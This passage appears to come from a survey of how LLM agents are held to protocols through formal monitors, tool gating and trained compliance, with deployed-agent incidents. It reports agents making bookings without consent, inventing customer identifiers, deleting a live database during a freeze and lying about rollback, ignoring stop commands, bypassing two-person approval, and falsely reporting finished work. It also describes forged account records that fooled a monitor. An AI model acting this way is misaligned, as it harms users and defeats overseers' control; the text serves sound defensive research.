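Customer -> Agent: refuse[in ID, in change, in refund,
                          out reason, out answer]
Agent -> Booking:  cancel[in ID, in change, in consent, out done]
```

The agent can't send `cancel` without `consent`, which only `agree` creates. Each item can have only one value per ID. Since `agree` and `refuse` both create `answer`, the customer can send only one of them per ID. For the same reason, the agent can't send `cancel` twice under one ID, though the earlier temporal formula allowed it to. Cancelling S instead would require a new ID and a new description.

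Joshi, Singh and Chopra's *Ahoy* lets a language model take part in BSPL protocols. The user chooses the agent's roles and states a goal in ordinary language. A program called an adapter keeps the message history and works out which messages the agent may send next. The model chooses one and fills in the new items, and the adapter checks the completed message before sending it.

Without any new code, an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 bought a pen from the cheaper of two sellers and arranged packing under a different protocol. It then played roles in both protocols at once, exchanging 20 messages without mixing up their data. The adapter didn't reject any proposed messages in the tests, so the model could follow these protocols, but the adapter's enforcement was never used. There were only a few tests, with one model and no comparison system, and Joshi and colleagues list a more rigorous evaluation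 as future work.

The adapter checks only whether the protocol permits a message, so it can send one that misrepresents what the user meant. The model chose express delivery when a user wanted it "ASAP", and chose standard delivery without asking when a user gave no preference. The adapter would have accepted the opposite choice in either case. It would also send `agree` for R if a customer's own agent produced that from "yes, but not that one".

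Joshi and colleagues suggest that agents should ask their users before making new commitments, but not before routine steps that fulfil existing ones. A traveller's agent would then ask before buying a ticket but not before downloading the boarding pass.

### Monitoring recorded attacks

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested how well formal monitors work by replaying existing records of agent behaviour, without running any agents. Their rules use a temporal logic that can refer to particular objects and to elapsed time. Five general rules each require an approval before one type of risky action: deleting something, disabling a protection, making a payment, sending data out, or changing a device or its settings.

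AgentDojo provides about 36,700 recorded runs, but the main result comes from 6,899 runs of GPT-4o. STAC contains 483 attacks made of tool calls that each look harmless. R-Judge contains agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe.

| Records | Harmful cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (GPT-4o) | 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks | 29.3% of 123 runs |
| STAC | 71.8% of 483 attacks | No harmless cases in the set |
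| R-Judge | 23.6% of 301 unsafe records | 16.3% of 270 safe records |

Across 22 models in AgentDojo, detection rates ranged from 48.4% to 91.7%. If one run in a hundred contained a successful attack, only about 2% of alarms would be genuine at the GPT-4o rates. Kekatos and colleagues recommend using the general rules to choose runs for human review, not to block actions.

The AgentDojo result provides little evidence about temporal logic, because each run contains only one user message, which sets the task. The user cannot approve anything the agent proposes later, so every risky action lacked an approval, and a list of risky tool names would have produced the same alarms. In the banking tasks, where legitimate work often involves payments, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs.

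Kekatos and colleagues then looked for approvals in 1,980 recorded runs of *τ-bench*, where the simulated customer writes about seven messages per run. They found language granting permission before a change in 52.5% of runs. But 88.7% of runs contained a change, so about 36% had a change and no recognised permission. In some of those runs the agent may have skipped the confirmation, and in others the customer may have agreed in words that the search missed. The search might also have counted "yes, but not that one" as permission.

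The program also made errors in identifying tool calls. It sorted tools by keywords in their names, and an early version wrongly matched "ack", short for acknowledgement, in the names of unrelated Slack tools and misclassified some read-only tools. Fixing these errors raised the detection rate on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%. In a separate check, the program's labels fully matched hand-assigned labels for 47 of 54 tool names.

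In one STAC case, the agent calls a tool named `confirm_for_deletion` and then deletes something. The monitor records the call as an approval, though the tool's name doesn't establish that a person agreed. Every case in STAC is an attack, so the monitor misses one here by raising no alarm. Across STAC, four monitors, including one with a machine-checked proof of correctness, raised the same 347 alarms. Their agreement confirms that they applied the rules correctly, but because they all read the same events, it doesn't confirm that those events were right.

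More specific rules did better when the records contained the necessary data. One rule allowed payments only to accounts that appeared in earlier account records. In GPT-4o's banking runs, the rule cut false alarms from 44% to 24% of the 25 harmless runs, but it also lowered detection from 79.2% to 70.0%.

An attacker could exploit this reliance on history. When Kekatos and colleagues added text that imitated an account record, the monitor stopped flagging 94% of the payment runs it had previously caught. They fixed this by trusting only data returned by a lookup the agent itself had made. The fix stopped every attack they tested and didn't change detection or false alarms on the original records, so only a test with an attacker could distinguish the two versions. An airline needs the same precaution for consent, because a "yes" inside an email the agent reads is not the customer's reply.

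Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for each event, including the time, the actor, the object and an identifier for any approval. None of the three attack collections includes real times, so they could test time limits only on logs they had written themselves. They add that the approval field will stay empty if the user never gets a turn in which to approve.

### Writing the rule

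Someone also has to translate the policy into a formula. Language models can draft one, but measuring their error rate requires a correct formula to compare against. The airline's confirmation sentence had at least three formal readings, so a translation could be right under one and wrong under another. Comparing formulas as text is also unreliable, because two formulas that look different may permit the same traces, and changing one word can change the verdict.

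A more useful test is to run the formula on short conversations and ask airline staff whether the verdicts are right. These four would expose the problems described earlier:

- A customer asks about baggage and leaves.
- A customer agrees to cancel R, and the agent changes S.
- A customer agrees once, and the agent makes the same booking twice.
- A customer agrees and then writes "wait", but the agent goes ahead.

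The staff wouldn't need to read temporal logic. But this test can't reveal a rule that nobody translated, and such gaps accounted for almost all the violations ContrAgent missed.

In *FASTRIC* (Jin, 2025), the designer describes the protocol's states and transitions in the prompt instead of in a separate formal language, and the language model interprets them. Jin tested a maths tutor for young children that offers easy and hard questions. After each answer, the child can write "more" for another question at the same level or "change" to switch. Jin wrote four versions of the prompt, from a brief description to detailed numbered steps, and ran each 20 times on three models. The score is the share of a 21-turn conversation completed before the first violation.

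| Model | Brief | Some detail | Explicit steps | Most detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Phi4-14.7B | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

Two of the failures were errors in recognising events. When the child wrote "yes", which wasn't one of the options, some tutors treated it as "more" instead of asking again. With the most detailed prompt, ChatGPT-5 sometimes rejected "more" because the prompt had "MORE" in capitals.

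Jin concludes that each model has its own best level of prompt detail, but the prompts also differed in content. Only the most detailed prompt told the tutor to ask again after an invalid command, although Jin scored every version against that requirement. That instruction probably also encouraged ChatGPT-5 to reject lower-case commands. The test covers one small protocol and models from 2025, so it is weak evidence for a general law about prompt detail. Jin marked all 240 runs by hand and notes that an automated checker would need checking too.

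### What MCP and Agent2Agent leave open

*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 agent protocols and finds that most specify how to deliver and format messages, but few help agents agree on what the messages mean. Its example is a request to book a flight to Springfield, which could mean the city in Illinois or the one in Massachusetts. It rates MCP as having no support for clarification, shared context or checking that both sides understand a request the same way.

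The Model Context Protocol (MCP, 2026) lets a server ask the user for information during a task, so the verdict on clarification is too harsh. The reply is "accept" if the user submits the information, "decline" if the user refuses, and "cancel" if the user dismisses the request. MCP also requires clients to offer clear ways to decline or cancel, and to let users review a form before sending it. An airline could use this to get a definite answer without interpreting a typed reply.

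The form would still need careful design. "Accept" means the customer submitted the form, so a customer could select "no" in a yes-or-no field and still produce an "accept", which a monitor that read only the reply type would record as consent. The question is ordinary text, so the server also has to ensure the question describes the same change as the tool call awaiting an answer.

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced, lets agents give each other tasks. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, it standardises tasks, messages, task outputs and the card that describes each agent. Each agent's tools, memory and plans stay hidden from the other. The card's description is ordinary prose, such as "Agent that helps users with recipes and cooking", the example in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*.

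Google Cloud's *REST Resource* lists task states including "working", "input required" and "completed". "Input required" means the agent needs more information from the user, but it doesn't define which replies count as consent. After the user replies "yes, but not that one", the task could return to "working" whether the agent was about to cancel R, cancel S or ask another question.

Yuan and colleagues say A2A supports clarification and shared context, but only partly supports verification. Joshi and colleagues are more critical, arguing that A2A reduces all communication to delegating tasks, whereas BSPL lets designers define whatever messages an application needs. A2A messages can carry structured data, so two companies could agree on their own `agree` and `refuse` messages and send them through A2A, but a third company's agent wouldn't be able to interpret them.

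### A judge that reads the text

Scoring has an advantage when the harm lies in what someone wrote, because a model judge reads the conversation directly and needs no list of events. Most of the unsafe R-Judge records involve problems such as privacy leaks, misinformation or bad advice, which explains why the monitors caught so few of them. About 29% of the STAC cases also depend on harmful text or misplaced trust in tool results.

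For consent, however, the judge still has to determine what the customer meant and which booking the reply concerned. If the judge gives only a score, the airline can't tell whether it misread the reply or detected the violation but gave it little weight. The judges described earlier also missed violations late in a run and gave credit for half-met requirements.

A language model could instead do a narrower task, labelling each customer message "yes", "no" or "unclear" according to whether it agrees to change c as the agent has just described it. The program would store the label beside the original text, and the monitor would apply the rule. People could then check a sample of labels and measure each kind of error.

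If the model labels 1% of refusals as consent, 10,000 refusals will produce 100 false approvals, and even a correct monitor will let the agent act on them. For changes that are hard to undo, a confirmation button that names the booking avoids this error but interrupts the conversation.

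## Whether agents keep to a protocol when prompted, restricted or trained

An agent may break the rules of a protocol even if every event in the conversation is recorded correctly. A developer can state a rule in the prompt, restrict the agent by having a program withhold or block forbidden actions, or train the model to comply. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that an agent can follow a rule in its prompt until a customer pushes back, and that restriction reliably stops the actions it covers. How restriction affects task success depends largely on what the agent does next.

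### The confirmation rule under pressure

Sikaroudi tested the confirmation rule in October 2026 on the 50 airline tasks of *τ-bench*. Two agents had the airline's policy in their prompts. The standard agent could use every tool at every step. The Concordat agent could write to the database only if the customer's latest message contained "yes", "yep" or "yeah".

With cooperative customers, the prompt was enough to keep the agent to the protocol. Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 44 tasks as either agent, and every change the standard agent made came directly after the customer explicitly said yes.

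Sikaroudi then told the simulated customers to be in a hurry. The first time the agent asked them to confirm a change, they were to push back without saying "yes". If the agent asked again, they would say yes, so an agent could still complete every task by asking twice. Claude Haiku 5.5 attempted the tasks three times, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the customer, although a usage limit cut some attempts short. The older gpt-4.1 played both agent and customer in one run of the 50 tasks.

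| Model | Agent | Passed | Attempts with an unconfirmed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 112 of 128 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 105 of 128 | 0 |
| gpt-4.1 | Standard | 20 of 50 | 13 |
| gpt-4.1 | Concordat | 22 of 50 | 0 |

In one task, a customer wanted to downgrade a family's flights and, when asked to confirm, replied "just do it and stop asking". The standard agent, running gpt-4.1, made a booking nobody had requested, later changed the original one too, and failed the task. The Concordat agent explained that it needed a clear yes, described the change again, got the yes and passed.

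Access to tools may also affect whether an agent keeps to a protocol. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B never gave advice that broke the policy when it could only write text. When it had tools, it attempted or made prohibited transfers in 63% of ordinary scenarios and 85% of ambiguous ones. The model dates from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents, but a test of what a model writes can miss violations it commits with tools.

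### Why Concordat scored zero

Sikaroudi counted a change as unconfirmed if the customer's latest message contained no explicit yes. Concordat withholds the write tools under the same condition, so it could not make an unconfirmed change unless the software had a bug. The informative results are the standard agent's violations and the effect on task success.

The violations look genuine. Sikaroudi read the customer messages that preceded 49 of the flagged changes. In 47 cases, the customer had objected or written something that confirmed nothing, such as a user ID. In the other two, the customer had said "go ahead", which a less strict airline might accept as confirmation.

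The Concordat agent's zero violations don't show that every customer consented, because the keyword check for consent would also accept "yes, that's my email address". The cooperative test used an earlier version of Concordat that also accepted "go ahead" and "proceed". In that test, the agent made one change that the stricter definition would count as a violation.

### The cost in completed tasks

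The Concordat agent passed seven fewer attempts than the standard agent with Haiku (p = 0.17) and two more with gpt-4.1 (p = 0.80). Chance could easily explain both differences, but the samples are too small to show that restriction doesn't lower the pass rate. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the change in pass rate would run from a loss of about 12 percentage points to a gain of 1 with Haiku, and from a loss of 12 to a gain of 20 with gpt-4.1.

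The pass counts also include attempts in which the standard agent broke the rule, as it did on 8 tasks in the first Haiku run under pressure. Across all three runs, there were 13 attempts that the standard agent passed and the Concordat agent failed. In 11 of those, the standard agent made the change without the customer's confirmation, while the Concordat agent transferred the customer to a human after repeated refusals. At most 101 of the standard agent's 112 passes therefore followed the confirmation rule, compared with all 105 of the Concordat agent's, by Sikaroudi's definition.

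So most of the lost tasks came from how the agent reacted when it couldn't act. Before the gpt-4.1 run, Sikaroudi added three sentences to the Concordat agent's prompt, telling it that pushback was neither a yes nor a reason to transfer the customer, and that it should restate the change and ask again. In that run, it transferred 7 customers, while the standard agent transferred 11. The model and the prompt changed together, so nobody can tell how much the new sentences helped.

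The study also covers only one domain, and real customers may apply pressure in ways it did not test. Sikaroudi had to rerun about two thirds of the gpt-4.1 tasks at a different time because of a rate limit.

### When blocking raises the success rate

Blocking tool calls can also help agents complete tasks. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) wrote four short programs, called gates, for the airline tasks in *τ²-Bench*. Before the agent changes the database, a gate checks the proposed call against the current data and the airline's policy. One gate, for example, checks whether the fare, timing and insurance allow a cancellation. If a gate rejects a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

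With gpt-4o-mini, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A second experiment with three times as many trials gave almost the same result, a rise from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26% of tasks in all five trials, up from 8%. With gpt-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test.

These gains are consistent with Sikaroudi's results because the rules are different. A cancellation that the fare rules forbid leaves the database in the wrong state, so blocking it gives the agent another chance to pass. But a cancellation without consent may leave the state the test expects, so enforcing the confirmation rule can improve an agent's conduct without raising its score.

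The gates also varied in accuracy. All 161 of the cancellation gate's rejections were correct, but only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 were. Reddy and colleagues attribute almost all the improvement to the cancellation gate, but removing it from a larger set of five gates lowered success by only 2 points, so its exact contribution is unclear. They also wrote the gates from the same policy that governs the test tasks, and haven't tried them on new tasks.

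An agent doesn't always recover after a gate correctly rejects a call. In one task, the same gate kept blocking gpt-4o-mini, which failed all five trials. Gates also brought no improvement in the benchmark's retail domain, where the tools already reject many forbidden calls.

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) got much worse results on *τ-bench* in *The Verifier Tax*, where a language model reviewed each proposed action. They tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, and each model planned, acted and reviewed its own actions. Overall success barely changed. The share of runs that succeeded without any violation never exceeded 5.3%, and the agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. The added planning step accounted for part of that increase.

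Sah and colleagues report that the reviewer caught as many as 94% of non-compliant proposals, and conclude that agents can't recover after a block. Recovery was poor, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the reviewer must also have approved many actions that a separate audit counted as violations. In the retail domain, where they report the 94% figure, the audit found violations in nearly all of GPT-OSS-20B's successful runs. The program let an action through after three rejections in a row, but this happened in fewer than 1.5% of the reviewed runs, too few to account for those violations.

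Most of those violations involved invented identifiers. In one run without a reviewer, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted this, and the agent received full reward. A program that compared each identifier with the customer's messages and earlier lookups could catch invented ones more reliably than a small model reviewing its own work.

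### Scoring a procedure with AgentLTL

A count of violations treats a run with one mistake like a run with ten. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, published in July, give each rule a weight and score the run by the share of the weight it satisfies:

`compliance = 1 − (weight of broken rules / weight of all rules)`

Suppose an airline gives weight 3 to looking up a booking before cancelling it, weight 4 to getting confirmation first, and weight 3 to cancelling exactly once. A run that skips only the confirmation scores 0.6. AgentLTL's traces contain tool calls but no chat messages, so the agent would have to request the confirmation through a tool.

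The same temporal-logic rules can be used to score a finished run, block calls while an agent works, or provide a reward for training. Elkoussy and Perez check liveness rules only in the final score because of the limits on monitors that Schneider identified.

Seven models attempted 12 kinds of procedure, built from loops, branches and lists and needing between 2 and 50 tool calls. The tools have names such as `tool_a` and perform fixed arithmetic, so knowledge of the world doesn't help. For each task, a program carries out the procedure correctly, and the rules come from its trace. The rules cover the choice of branch, the arguments, and the order and number of calls. Order and number make up about 73% of the weight.

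Each model worked under three conditions:

- **No enforcement:** the program only scores the finished run.
- **Block and warn:** the program blocks a forbidden call and warns the agent, but lets the call through if the agent immediately repeats it unchanged.
- **Block and stop:** the program blocks forbidden calls and ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

| Model | Right answers, no enforcement | Compliance, no enforcement | Block and warn | Block and stop |
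|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 32.5% | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 50.8% | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 43.3% | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.6% | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 98.9% | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.4% | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 82.8% | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block and warn improved compliance for five of the seven models. It also raised the share of right answers by 1.9 percentage points on average. Agents rarely insisted on a blocked call, so they seem to have treated the warning as useful advice.

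Stopping runs was less successful. Compared with no enforcement, it lowered compliance for three models and raised it for four, though for two of those four the gain was less than 0.01. (The paper describes it as the worst condition for four models, but its figures show three.) An agent that has to stop can't make the calls that other rules still require, so one repeated mistake can lead to several more broken rules. With real tools, stopping can do lasting damage, for example if the agent has cancelled an airline customer's old booking but not yet made the new one.

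DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer 94.4% of the time but scored only 0.735 for compliance. It passed 15.3% of the checks on the overall order of calls. Qwen3-Next-80B had higher compliance, at 0.874, but gave the right answer less than half the time. A developer would need both measures to notice DeepSeek's departures from the procedure and Qwen's wrong answers.

The rules require the order of steps in one reference trace, so some departures from them are harmless. If an agent can process three items in any order, starting with the third may break a rule without affecting anything else. DeepSeek's many right answers suggest that at least some of the required order didn't matter. An airline needs rules only for the order it cares about, such as getting confirmation before making a change.

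Elkoussy and Perez could generate their rules automatically because they had a correct trace for every task, but a company would need experts to write and check its rules. Real tools can also fail or return ambiguous results, which the arithmetic tools never do.

### Advice after a block

When a call is blocked, an agent may need to know what it can do instead. In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that suggests a permitted alternative. Claude Opus 5 first translates a written manual into temporal rules and limits on arguments. A program then converts the temporal rules into a game between the agent and its environment, the method used to check whether a specification is realisable. For each point in the game, the program works out which calls would make compliance impossible and which would bring the task closer to completion.

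In one example, the manual allows business class on short flights only for urgent trips. Without a monitor, agents often invented an urgent reason. AgentSpec, a rule-based monitor, blocked the business-class request in 13 of 20 runs but offered no alternative, and 5 runs ended without a flight. MENTOR instead suggests the same flight in economy.

DynaGuard, which uses a language model to judge each call, failed worse on an airline task. It blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because the agent didn't have the user's confirmation. The manual didn't require confirmation for those calls, and the agent had no way to satisfy the judge.

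Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and measured the share of tasks on which the agent succeeded every time. On airline tasks adapted from *τ²-Bench*, MENTOR raised this share from 34% to 61% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 55% to 64% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Each figure has a standard error of about 7 points, so Haiku's gain could be due to chance. Haiku's average success rate stayed at 67%, and the share of tasks it completed at least once fell from 75% to 70%, so any benefit was in consistency rather than in the range of tasks it could do.

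MENTOR relies on a second language model, the labeler, to turn task descriptions and tool results into events. In one domain, with Qwen3 as the agent and GPT-4.1 as the labeler, 80% of tasks succeeded in all three runs. When the labeler was an open model without special training, this fell to between 2% and 7%. With no monitor, Qwen3 succeeded in all five runs on 33% of the tasks, which is a harder test than succeeding in all three. A monitor that gets the events wrong can therefore make an agent much less reliable than it would be with no monitor.

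These results agree with AgentLTL's finding that agents often do better when they can correct a blocked call. They don't replicate Sikaroudi's test of consent, because MENTOR checks only tool calls and isn't designed for tasks that require the agent to talk to people.

Anand and colleagues found another case of a benchmark rewarding broken procedures. In SOP-Bench's patient-registration tasks, agents must look up details such as insurance status and pass them to the registration tool. The test version of that tool returns the correct result whatever it receives. In 68% of the runs that Qwen3 supposedly completed without a monitor, the details it passed on didn't match the lookups.

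### Violations without a difficult customer

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, studied rules in the documentation of agent "skills", which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools. A language model translates the documentation into temporal rules, and VIGIL converts the agent's tool calls into events. A logic solver then checks the events against each rule and identifies any call that broke it.

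On 152 recorded runs, VIGIL found 69 of 72 violations and wrongly flagged 8 of 80 harmless runs. Claude Opus 4.6, judging the complete runs directly, found 48 of the violations and wrongly flagged 5 harmless runs. On AgentDojo, where a single call usually reveals the violation, the two performed almost equally well. Formal checking therefore seems to help most when a rule depends on several steps.

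VIGIL's mistakes came from how actions were recorded as events and how rules were translated. It missed a script that created an archive and deleted the original file, because the two actions appeared as a single tool call. It also flagged a change to one calendar entry after the translation dropped the word "bulk" from a rule about bulk changes.

Li and colleagues then ran VIGIL on 216 runs that used published skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks. It raised 44 alarms, and the researchers confirmed violations in 34 of the runs. In one of these, the documentation required the agent to stop if a command-line tool was missing or out of date. The version check didn't return the expected result, but the agent deployed anyway.

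This shows that agents can break written rules even when no customer is pushing them to, so Haiku's clean record with cooperative customers doesn't extend to all agents and rules. Some of the 34 cases reflect gaps in the documentation, though, such as a requirement that appears in one skill but not another. The study also doesn't measure how enforcement affects task success. Li and colleagues replaced external commands with stand-ins that only logged each request, and VIGIL identified the calls it would have blocked when it replayed the traces.

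### Refusals that pass the grounding check

Temporal rules can also test whether an agent's answer comes from its tools or from memory. Elkoussy and Perez asked three models where particular functions and classes were defined in 16 public Python projects. The models could list folders and read files. An answer passed the grounding check if every name, path and number in it had appeared in a tool result.

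With an ordinary prompt, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-397B were right about half the time, but none of their right answers passed the check. Both models were probably recalling code from training. Accuracy across the three models fell from 52% on the most popular projects to 24% on the least popular, which is consistent with recall, although the projects also differed in size and complexity.

A stricter prompt instructed the models to answer only from what they had read, or refuse. More answers passed the check, but for the two larger models most of the increase came from refusals. A refusal such as "I couldn't find it" passes vacuously because it contains no names or paths, just as an agent satisfies a contract when the contract's assumption fails. The share of answers that were both right and grounded rose only to 3.4% for Gemma and 0.3% for Qwen3.5. A separate rule would have to require an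 answer whenever the files contain one.

A language model judging the same runs agreed with the check 77.6% of the time. Both rejected most answers, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.09, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

Elkoussy and Perez's figures don't support their conclusion that the judge treats passing the check as necessary but not sufficient. The check passed 20.9% of answers and the judge accepted 6.4%. If the judge had accepted only answers that passed the check, the two would have agreed on about 85% of answers. They agreed on 77.6%, which means that more than half the answers the judge accepted had failed the check.

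### Training on the protocol

Elkoussy and Perez also used the compliance score to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 300 exercises of up to 8 tool calls each. They used GRPO with a reward that had three parts:

`reward = 0.5 × compliance + 0.25 × answer + 0.25 × closeness`

The answer part is 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 otherwise. Closeness, which compares the agent's calls with the reference trace, is exp(−d), where d increases by 1 for each missing, extra or substituted call and by 0.5 for each call with the wrong arguments.

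| Test | Right answers before | Right answers after | Compliance before | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full benchmark | 13.4% | 57.2% | 0.562 | 0.775 |
| Two procedures left out of training | 7.7% | 46.2% | 0.628 | 0.803 |
| Familiar procedures with renamed tools | 23.1% | 61.5% | 0.647 | 0.772 |

Training reduced the average number of tool calls on the full benchmark from 50.5 to 9.1. The original model often cycled through its tools without making progress, and the trained model did this much less. The results with renamed tools show that the model had learned more than a list of tool names.

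The evidence that it learned procedures in general is weaker. Only one kind of procedure in the full benchmark had no counterpart in training, and accuracy on it rose from 13.3% to 46.7%. On another kind, which combines nested loops with branches, the trained model still got nothing right. The comparison between the original and trained models also doesn't separate the effects of the reward's three parts, so training on right answers alone might have produced some of the improvement.

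When developers use a protocol as a reward, a program can check each rule without a judge, so the model can't raise its score by writing answers that sound convincing. A run that fails overall can still earn credit for the steps it got right. Developers can also reuse the same rules in the finished product's monitor.

But, like a rubric, a weighted reward still allows trade-offs. The airline run that skips confirmation scores 0.6 for compliance and does everything else right. If the missing confirmation is its only difference from the reference trace, its reward is 0.3 + 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.64, and training would reinforce it if the rest of its group did worse. The closeness term is also a problem because it favours one trace, whereas a protocol usually permits many. An agent that looked up a booking a second time before cancelling it would lose about 0.16 of its reward, even if no rule forbade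 the extra lookup.

Models can game formal rules just as they can game rubrics. If the reward included only prohibitions, an agent could earn full marks by doing nothing. AgentLTL discourages this by requiring certain calls and rewarding right answers. Mistakes in recording events are harder to guard against. If a program counts any message containing "yes" as consent, training could teach an agent to get a "yes" by asking "Is that your email address?" just before making a change.

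Training also doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep to the protocol in any single run. After training, Qwen3-4B still broke rules worth 22.5% of the total weight on average. For changes that are hard to undo, an airline would still need to withhold the tools from the agent until the customer agrees. Training could make the agent more likely to ask again instead of giving up.

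## Failures in deployed agents

Most of the evidence on whether agents keep to protocols comes from benchmarks, where researchers know the rules and can log every step. Evidence from deployed agents is less complete. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 incidents from two public databases and found that reports rarely describe matters such as approval requirements consistently. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find 6,623 complaints about agents' conduct in 163,487 Reddit posts, many of them about coding. Neither collection shows how common failures are, because both depend on what people chose to report.

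The agents in these incidents ran without the monitors and judges discussed here. Claims about what a protocol or a score would have done are therefore inferences, except where researchers tested them.

### Freezes and approval rules

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, an online programming platform. His project was under a "code and action freeze", and he had told the agent not to proceed without human approval. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the live database anyway, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data himself.

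As a protocol, the freeze is a short safety property:

`always (if freeze then ((not write) W lift_freeze))`

A program that stored the freeze and rejected writes until a person lifted it would probably have prevented the deletion, as long as it recognised the command as a write. Recognising writes can be difficult, because a coding agent can delete data through a database command, a script or a migration tool. Replit's main remedy avoids this problem by automatically separating development databases from live ones, so an agent working on a development database can't reach a live one. Masad also announced a mode in which the agent can plan and chat but not change code.

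A judge scoring a single response would have assessed only what the agent wrote. The judge might have rewarded the agent's candour in admitting that it had destroyed months of work, and would have penalised its false statement about the rollback only if the judge knew how Replit's rollback worked. A judge scoring the whole run, with the freeze in the rubric, would probably have marked the deletion as a serious violation, but only after the data was gone.

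A case from February 2026 shows how an agent can lose an approval rule altogether. Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her computer, to suggest which emails to archive or delete. Her instruction included "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026). The agent began deleting emails in bulk. Over the next few minutes Yue sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" from her phone, but it continued until she ran to the computer and ended the program. Accounts of the damage differ. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, Wang and colleagues put the loss at more than 200 emails, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempted deletion.

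According to Yue, the set-up had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the program had to summarise older messages, and the summary left out her instruction. If she is right, a rule stored outside the prompt would have survived. The program could also have suspended all tool calls as soon as she sent any message, without working out whether the message meant "stop".

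A judge that reads only the shortened history will also miss the violation, because that history omits the instruction to wait. The judge needs the original log to score the run correctly.

A rule stored in a program can still fail if the program misidentifies who is acting. In December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro was using an engineer's elevated access to fix a bug. Changes to live systems normally needed approval from two people, but according to Wang and colleagues the inherited access let Kiro bypass this requirement. Kiro deleted and recreated an environment, which took an Amazon cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

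A monitor that treated Kiro as the engineer would have allowed Kiro to do anything the engineer could do. So the protocol has to list the agent and the engineer as separate participants, as the global type for the airline does with the agent and the approver. A judge reading the whole run would need the log to make the same distinction. Scoring Kiro's final message would not show whose authority Kiro had used, unless the message mentioned it.

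### Permitted steps with wrong content

Mittal and colleagues classed 679 of the complaints as cases where the agent reported work it hadn't done. In one, the agent reported updating 15 files, but the user later found that one file still lacked the change. The agent was allowed to edit all of them, so it would not have violated a protocol that covers only permitted edits. A judge given only the final report would probably accept it, because the report is clear and plausible.

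Comparing the report with the log might expose the gap. A program could check that every file the agent reports as updated has an earlier write event:

`always (if reports_updated(f) then written(f))`

Even this might not have been enough. The user added that the agent had defined a function but never called it, so the log could contain a write to the file even though the change had no effect. A judge that can see the code and the whole run is more likely to notice this, and a test that runs the code is even more likely to catch it.

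A report can also mislead by omission, for example by not mentioning that a missing file blocked part of the work. To catch this, a judge needs to read the whole run, where it can see the failed call and check whether the report mentions it. A protocol could require the agent to mention every failed call before finishing, but a program or model would still have to decide whether a vague sentence counts as a mention.

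Scoring can also cause false reports. One Reddit user described measuring a support agent by how quickly it resolved tickets. The agent started marking tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed. Here a protocol is the obvious remedy, because the confirmation can be an event:

`(not resolve(t)) W customer_confirms(t)`

This is one anonymous account, but it describes the same kind of failure as rubric gaming, even though the rule was not hidden in a long list of criteria. Mittal and colleagues counted 127 complaints about agents that passed a check without serving its purpose.

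Some errors in an agent's output call for an ordinary input-output requirement. An agent from Lovable, which builds apps from written descriptions, wrote a login check with inverted logic, so it blocked authorised users and admitted strangers. Wang and colleagues report that more than 170 apps went live with the flaw and that one exposed 18,697 user records. A protocol that requires testing before publication helps only if the tests cover the right cases. Here, two tests would have been enough, one checking that an authorised user can get in and one checking that a stranger can't. A judge scoring the code as a single response might also have caught the error if it read the condition carefully, and seeing the rest of the run would have helped little.

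The text of a response can also contradict the agent's actions. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes AgentTrust, a tool that combines a language model's score for each reply with a check on which tools the agent called. In one example, a weather agent politely refuses an unrelated request, which earns a high text score. But the trace shows that before refusing, the agent called tools missing from its published description, so AgentTrust sets the score to zero. Red Hat gives no figures for how often this happens, and the tool covers only single-turn exchanges.

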